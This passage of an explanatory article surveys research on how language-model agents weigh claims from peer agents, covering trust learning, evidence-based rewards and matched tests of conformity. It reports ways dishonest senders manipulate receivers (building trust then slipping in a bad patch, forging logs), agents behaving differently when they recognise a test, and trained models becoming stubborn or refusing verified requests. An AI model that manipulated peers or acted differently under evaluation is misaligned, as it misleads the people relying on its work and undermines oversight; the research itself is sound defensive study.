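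A later paper, *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), found something similar with false memories that spread through a group. A Llama 3 model trained only to resist had learned to contradict the other agents, and it went from right to wrong on 38.5 percent of questions after they had given it the correct account.

Balanced training also helped teams of models. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired the large model with a small one and the large model answered first, the small one often persuaded it to abandon right answers. After training, the order in which they answered mattered much less, and the pair's average accuracy rose from about 72 to 74 percent.

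When a trained 8-billion-parameter model decided whether to give way to another speaker, its decision depended almost entirely on how probable it found its own answer and the other speaker's. Those two probabilities were enough to predict 96 percent of its decisions, and the other speaker's confidence made no significant difference. This is encouraging, because confident wording is easy to produce. But it also means that the model relies on what it already knows. It has no such knowledge about a flaw in unfamiliar code, so it could still accept a plausible false report about that code.

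### Learning whom to trust from past rounds

When an agent can't judge an answer, it can still assess how reliable the sender is. Epistemic Context Learning, a method Zhou and colleagues published in January 2026, teaches a model to assess this from a record of earlier questions and each peer's answers.

Giving a model its peers' record doesn't ensure that the model will use it. Zhou and colleagues trained small models with the record and the current answers in a single prompt, then tested them with the peers' roles swapped, so that the peer with the perfect record now gave wrong answers. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, because the models had been judging the current answers and largely ignoring the record.

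Their method therefore has two stages:

1. The model sees only the record. It writes a profile of the peers and names the most reliable one.
2. The model sees the profile, the new question and the peers' answers to it, and gives its own answer.

In training, the model gets 1 point in the first stage for naming the right peer and a separate reward in the second stage for a right answer. Adding the first reward to single-stage training lowered accuracy on mathematics from 73 to 62 percent, because the model used clues in the current answers to guess which peer was reliable.

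The main tests used four peers and five past rounds. In the harder version, one peer was always right, and the other three argued well for wrong answers. On 90 general knowledge questions where the peers gave only their answers, Qwen 3-4B scored 82 to 86 percent with the method and 70 percent without the record. A model about eight times its size scored 76 percent without the record. When the peers were ordinary models trying to answer correctly, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

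Most of Qwen 3-4B's gain came from the two-stage prompts rather than the training. It scored 82 to 84 percent with the prompts alone. Training helped Qwen 3-8B much more, raising its score from 54–70 percent to 78–83 percent.

The record doesn't mark which past answers were right, so the model has to infer this. On hard science questions, the trained small models identified the reliable peer only 40 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A receiver that records whether each patch worked avoids this difficulty because it can count the successes.

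Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the learned trust generalises. The method beat models without the record when there were two, three or four peers, and when there were two, five or eight past rounds. It did worse when a reliable peer became unreliable. The table gives the accuracy of larger models on 40 hard science questions. These models used the two-stage prompts without training.

| Model | Without the record | Two stages | Two stages, trusted peer now wrong | Without the record, all peers wrong | Two stages, all peers wrong |
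|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 83% | 63% | 58% | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 85% | 75% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 98% | 35% | 73% | 35% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained most from trusting the right peer and lost most when that peer was wrong. A sender would exploit this trust by submitting five working fixes and then a bad one. With all peers wrong, Gemini scored 35 percent. Having it answer the question alone first, and adding that answer to the second stage, raised the score to 55 percent, still below the 73 percent it scored without any record. Each question counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

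### Rewarding evidence

Luo and colleagues went back to the reward. Their method, PROVE, gives a verdict a score that depends on whether the agent had the evidence when it decided:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work was good | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work was bad | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

When an agent doesn't have the log, rejecting a claim always gets a higher reward than accepting it, however often the other agent is right. But rejecting everything isn't the best policy, because a correct verdict made with the log gets a higher reward than refusing to look. The training also rewards messages that help to deliver the log, private notes that lead to a good verdict in the next episode, and correct answers to the agent's own task. Without that last reward, the model became worse at its own task.

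Before training, both agents accepted each other's work without the log in 65 percent of episodes. After training, they did so in 1 percent, and they solved their own tasks about as often as before. The trained agents were still told that their rejections were wrong, but they rarely acted on it. One responded by planning to request the log in pieces. The trained agents also behaved this way when the researchers reworded the rule, and when they paired a trained agent with an untrained one, which kept accepting work without the log as before.

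When the log could be sent, the trained agents accepted work after reading it as often as the untrained ones did, so they had not just learned to reject. They still accepted without an exact copy of the log in 33 percent of verdicts, down from 47.5 percent. In nearly two thirds of those cases, they had received a log that was almost complete, or complete except for its formatting. All the tests used the same kinds of task as the training, with ten new sequences.

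PROVE trains an agent to follow a rule, which isn't always the best decision. At a probability of 0.87, merging the patch unchecked would gain 0.44 on average, but this reward would still train the agent to refuse. The strict rule is easier to defend when the agent's job is to check. The 87 percent comes from agents that were doing their work properly, and that rate may fall once they can count on approval.

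### What can still go wrong

An agent that has learned to resist persuasion may also resist its owner. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that their training method could make models more "stubborn" and harder to control, and their tests on trivia questions don't show whether it does.

Simpler remedies also usually make models stubborn. Hussain and Nielbo tried five ways of prompting models that had to answer immediately, and every method that significantly improved resistance to wrong peers also made the models less willing to learn from correct ones. On general knowledge, the strongest published method raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered openness to correct peers by 15.3. Letting the models reason first improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only on subjects where they could work out the answer themselves. On hard science and factual recall, it improved one and worsened the other,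 as the other methods had. This suggests that an agent needs evidence of its own to become more discerning, and that changing its attitude towards its peers isn't enough.

A model can also learn to trust signs that a liar can copy. In the same study, peers that gave a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive than peers that gave only an answer, and peers that claimed to be certain were less persuasive. A liar can easily add a reason and avoid claiming certainty. Even PROVE has this weakness, because a program compares the received log with the original only during training. After training, the receiver has no original, so a dishonest sender could invent a log. Luo and colleagues suggest using signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can edit afterwards.

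Senders learn too, which is why prover-verifier games include a dishonest prover. Xue and colleagues' attacker needed only more training to get past a fixed filter. A receiver that has learned to merge patches whose reports give a specific account of the fault can gain from this at first, then lose once senders write such accounts for bad patches too.

The receiver will notice this only if it keeps checking some of the patches it would otherwise merge. Sending one in ten to the specialist, at 0.5 each, costs an average of 0.05 per patch.

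## Testing how well an agent assesses claims

After changing how an agent handles claims, a developer needs to know whether the change worked. How often the agent ends up with the right answer doesn't measure its vigilance, and neither does how often its peers change its mind.

Two agents can get the same final score even though one is much easier to mislead. For example, suppose two agents each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly before reading their peers' answers. Afterward, the first corrects 10 of its 40 errors and keeps all its right answers, while the second corrects 30 errors but abandons 20 right answers, so both finish with 70.

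An agent's final accuracy also depends on how many of its peers are right. In one experiment for *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4o four peers' answers to questions it had first answered wrongly. Its final answer was right 5.6 percent of the time when no peer was right, 14.0 percent with one right peer, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three.

Counting how often an agent changes its answers also doesn't show how well it assesses claims. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. Qwen2.5-7B followed the peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5 percent of its right answers when all six gave the same wrong answer and correcting 98.2 percent of its errors when all six gave the right one. Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4 percent of its right answers, but it also corrected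 only 5.0 percent of its errors, so the low first figure isn't evidence of vigilance.

### A matched test

A better test starts with an answer that the agent gives alone. The tester then returns to that same answer three times, in separate conversations:

1. The agent sees its own answer and reconsiders it. This is the reflection control.
2. It also sees its peers' answers.
3. It also sees its peers' reasoning.

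The instruction to reconsider needs to be worded the same way in trials with and without peers. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer questions again, it changed 8.8 percent of its answers, and when they asked it to reconsider, it changed 16.7 percent. A tester who worded the instruction differently in the two kinds of trial could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for peer influence.

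The tester first sorts the changes by cause. If the agent changes its answer in the first run, peers didn't cause the change. If it keeps its answer in the first run but switches to a peer's answer in the second, the peers' answers probably caused the switch. If it switches only in the third run, the reasoning probably caused the switch. The tester then sorts the changes by result, into corrections, new errors and switches from one wrong answer to another. Switches between wrong answers leave the score unchanged but still show influence.

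The tester should shuffle the labels on the options, because models often prefer some labels to others. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models sets of options that were all acceptable, and the models' choices were uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests. If another model grades the answers, the tester should hide the peers' messages from it, because they might influence the grader too. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) checks for this by keeping the answer fixed and varying only what the grader sees.

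### What five GPT-4o agents did

Hao and colleagues ran the matched test with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs to test.

| When the agent changed its answer | Changes | Corrections | New errors | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On reflection, without peers | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
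| After seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after seeing peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

When the agents reflected on their answers with no input from peers, they changed 37 percent of them. Of the 3,277 answers they kept, they dropped 29.3 percent in favor of a peer's answer in the second run. They changed 2,436 answers in that run overall, but more than half of those had also changed on reflection alone, so the peers would have seemed far more influential without the control.

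The table understates how well the agents used their peers' answers, because an agent can adopt the right answer only if a peer has it. Among the agents that started wrong and stayed wrong on reflection, 49 percent had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues left these agents out and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. With those adjustments, the agents made 33 percent of the possible corrections and 24 percent of the possible new errors after seeing their peers' answers, which is a modest sign of vigilance.

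Reading peers' reasoning didn't make the group more accurate than reflection did. On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 45.9 percent of the time after reading the reasoning and 42.2 percent after reflection. But across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time with either method. Compared with reflection, reading the reasoning corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57 percent more tokens.

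These rates are specific to GPT-4o, an older model. When they only reflected on their answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of them and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 48 percent, when it could see its peers' answers. The 23 models that Hussain and Nielbo tested gave up between 1.8 and 83.7 percent of their right answers on the same general knowledge test when their peers were unanimously wrong. The rate also depends on the kind of question. Of those models, the one that gave up the fewest right answers on multiple-choice questions gave up 63 percent on factual recall. Developers therefore need to test their own agents on the kind of task those agents will do.

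### Why it is hard to block only the bad changes

Hao and colleagues also tried to reduce conformity by telling agents to change an answer only if they could give a concrete reason why it was wrong. They applied this instruction to the 20% of pairs most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

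The same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points in a high-risk group. Hao and colleagues chose that group with the help of the answer key, which a receiver in ordinary use doesn't have. But every agent in the group had started with the right answer, so resisting its peers could only help.

In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) explains that changing an answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so blocking only harmful changes requires knowing whether the agent was right to begin with. Hu measured how well signals such as a model's confidence and internal activity separate its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. A classifier that read the models' stated reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46, no better than chance.

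The peers in Hu's tests offered no evidence or arguments, so this limit does not bind a receiver that runs the patch.

Corrections are also hard to compare with new errors because the questions an agent initially gets wrong tend to be harder. Qu and colleagues found that new errors rose from 15.6 percent when peers were divided to 62.9 percent when peers were unanimously wrong. Corrections rose only from 32.7 percent when peers were divided to 51.5 percent when peers were unanimously right. They concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but acknowledged that harder questions may explain part of the gap.

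One remedy is to keep the question the same and reverse the message's conclusion. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They gave a receiver its own evidence along with another agent's answer, then rewrote that agent's message to reach the opposite conclusion. In all 11 combinations of model and question set, the receiver's accuracy fell when they changed a right conclusion to a wrong one and rose when they changed a wrong conclusion to a right one. The receivers' own evidence had not changed, so they were following the message.

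### Choosing between two agents

Suppose a test shows that agent A accepts 90 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones, while agent B accepts 60 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. If a share *t* of incoming patch claims is true, and merging a good patch gains 2 while merging a bad one loses 10, the average values per claim are:

A: 0.90 × 2*t* − 0.60 × 10(1 − *t*) = 7.8*t* − 6

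B: 0.60 × 2*t* − 0.10 × 10(1 − *t*) = 2.2*t* − 1

A is better only if 5.6*t* is greater than 5, which means that more than about 89 percent of claims must be true.

| Share of claims that are true | Value of A | Value of B | Right decisions by A | Right decisions by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.10 | +0.10 | 65% | 75% |
| 75% | −0.15 | +0.65 | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| 95% | +1.41 | +1.09 | 87.5% | 61.5% |

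When 75 percent of claims are true, A makes the right decision more often but still loses money because it merges too many bad patches. Whether A is better depends as much on the stakes as on the share of claims that are true. In the test copy, where a bad patch loses only 1, A is better when more than 45 percent of claims are true. A tester should therefore report both acceptance rates so that users can work out the result for their own stakes and share of true claims.

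The receiver could also tell an agent what share of claims is true and let it adjust, but this may not work well. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models without chat training adjusted too little when given such a figure, and some chat-trained versions adjusted too much.

### Telling correction from manipulation

The two acceptance rates mix an agent's ability to tell true claims from false ones with its general readiness to accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates them. It assumes that an agent accepts a claim when its conviction passes some threshold, and that conviction follows a bell curve which sits higher for true claims. The distance between the two curves is the agent's sensitivity, *d′*:

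*d′* = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Agent A has a sensitivity of 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, and agent B has 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. B is better at telling the claims apart and has a stricter threshold.

Basta and colleagues used this method in *Correction or Manipulation?* (October 2026). They asked each of seven models the same questions four times and kept only the questions that model answered consistently. Whether they were pushing towards a right or a wrong answer, the simulated users simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook. As a control, they only asked the model to double-check.

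The two GPT-6 models had sensitivities of about 1.5 to 1.8 under every kind of pressure. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to the user 96 to 100 percent of the time, whether the user was right or wrong, which was too often to estimate its sensitivity reliably.

The user cited a real textbook when right and an invented one when wrong, but never described its contents. Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in than plain disagreement did, and made four of them worse at telling correction from manipulation. DeepSeek gave in to 97 percent of the invented citations and 93 percent of the real ones. Because real textbooks always came with right answers, the experiment cannot show whether the models recognised the titles. Recognising them should have made the task easier, but four models still did worse.

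Basta and colleagues also prompted three of the models to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to recheck an answer, and to change it only for an argument or fact that held up. The table shows the results when the user claimed expertise. The last column is the average value if the models treated patch claims the same way and 75 percent of those claims were true.

| Model and prompt | Gave in when the user was right | Gave in when the user was wrong | Value per patch claim |
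|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary prompt | 99% | 97% | −0.95 |
| Llama, evidence prompt | 38% | 11% | +0.30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, ordinary prompt | 61% | 7% | +0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna, evidence prompt | 32% | 1% | +0.46 |

The prompt would help a receiver that used Llama and hurt one that used GPT-6 Luna, which was already careful enough. Across all kinds of pressure, only Llama's sensitivity clearly improved, partly because Llama no longer gave in almost every time. *Represented but misread* found a similar pattern in other judgments by language models. Changes meant to shift a model's threshold reliably did so in all 14 comparisons where acceptance was not already near its minimum or maximum, but they reliably changed its sensitivity in only three.

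Models may give more weight to these simulated users than to other agents, because developers train models to be helpful to users. But the simulated users gave no arguments, and another agent often would.

### Faults to check for in a test

1. There is no reflection control. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B debate hard arithmetic problems, the group scored 58.8 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for a single copy answering once. The debate looks very useful until you learn that the copies scored 61.0 percent when each revised its own answers alone, and 63.2 percent when they read reasoning about unrelated problems.

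2. Every sender lies, which rewards stubbornness in a test just as it does in training. In the customer-support test by Basta and colleagues, Ministral 8B changed an account without valid verification in only 1.3 percent of conversations, but it also refused half of the properly verified requests. Robinson and colleagues avoided this fault by giving agents both good and bad advice. Lies should also vary in timing, unlike those of the scout in Anthropic's experiment.

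3. The senders are weaker than those the agent will meet. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that more capable peers did more damage when they argued for wrong answers. Influence also depends on the pair. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), a Qwen model consistently influenced a Llama model of similar size more than the Llama model influenced it. Weak messages are as misleading as weak senders, so some of the wrong answers in a test should come with persuasive reasoning.

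4. The agent recognises the test. Several peers giving the same wrong answer in nearly the same words don't look like ordinary work, and an agent that notices may be more careful than usual. Suppose agent A recognises the test half the time and then rejects every false claim. It will seem to accept 30 percent of false claims when its usual rate is 60, and with 75 percent of claims true, its estimated value will be +0.60 when the real figure is −0.15. Neither Hao and colleagues nor Basta and colleagues report checking for this. A tester can make recognition less likely by mixing old patches into the agent's normal work, with the original senders' messages, as long as the agent cannot look up how those patches turned out.
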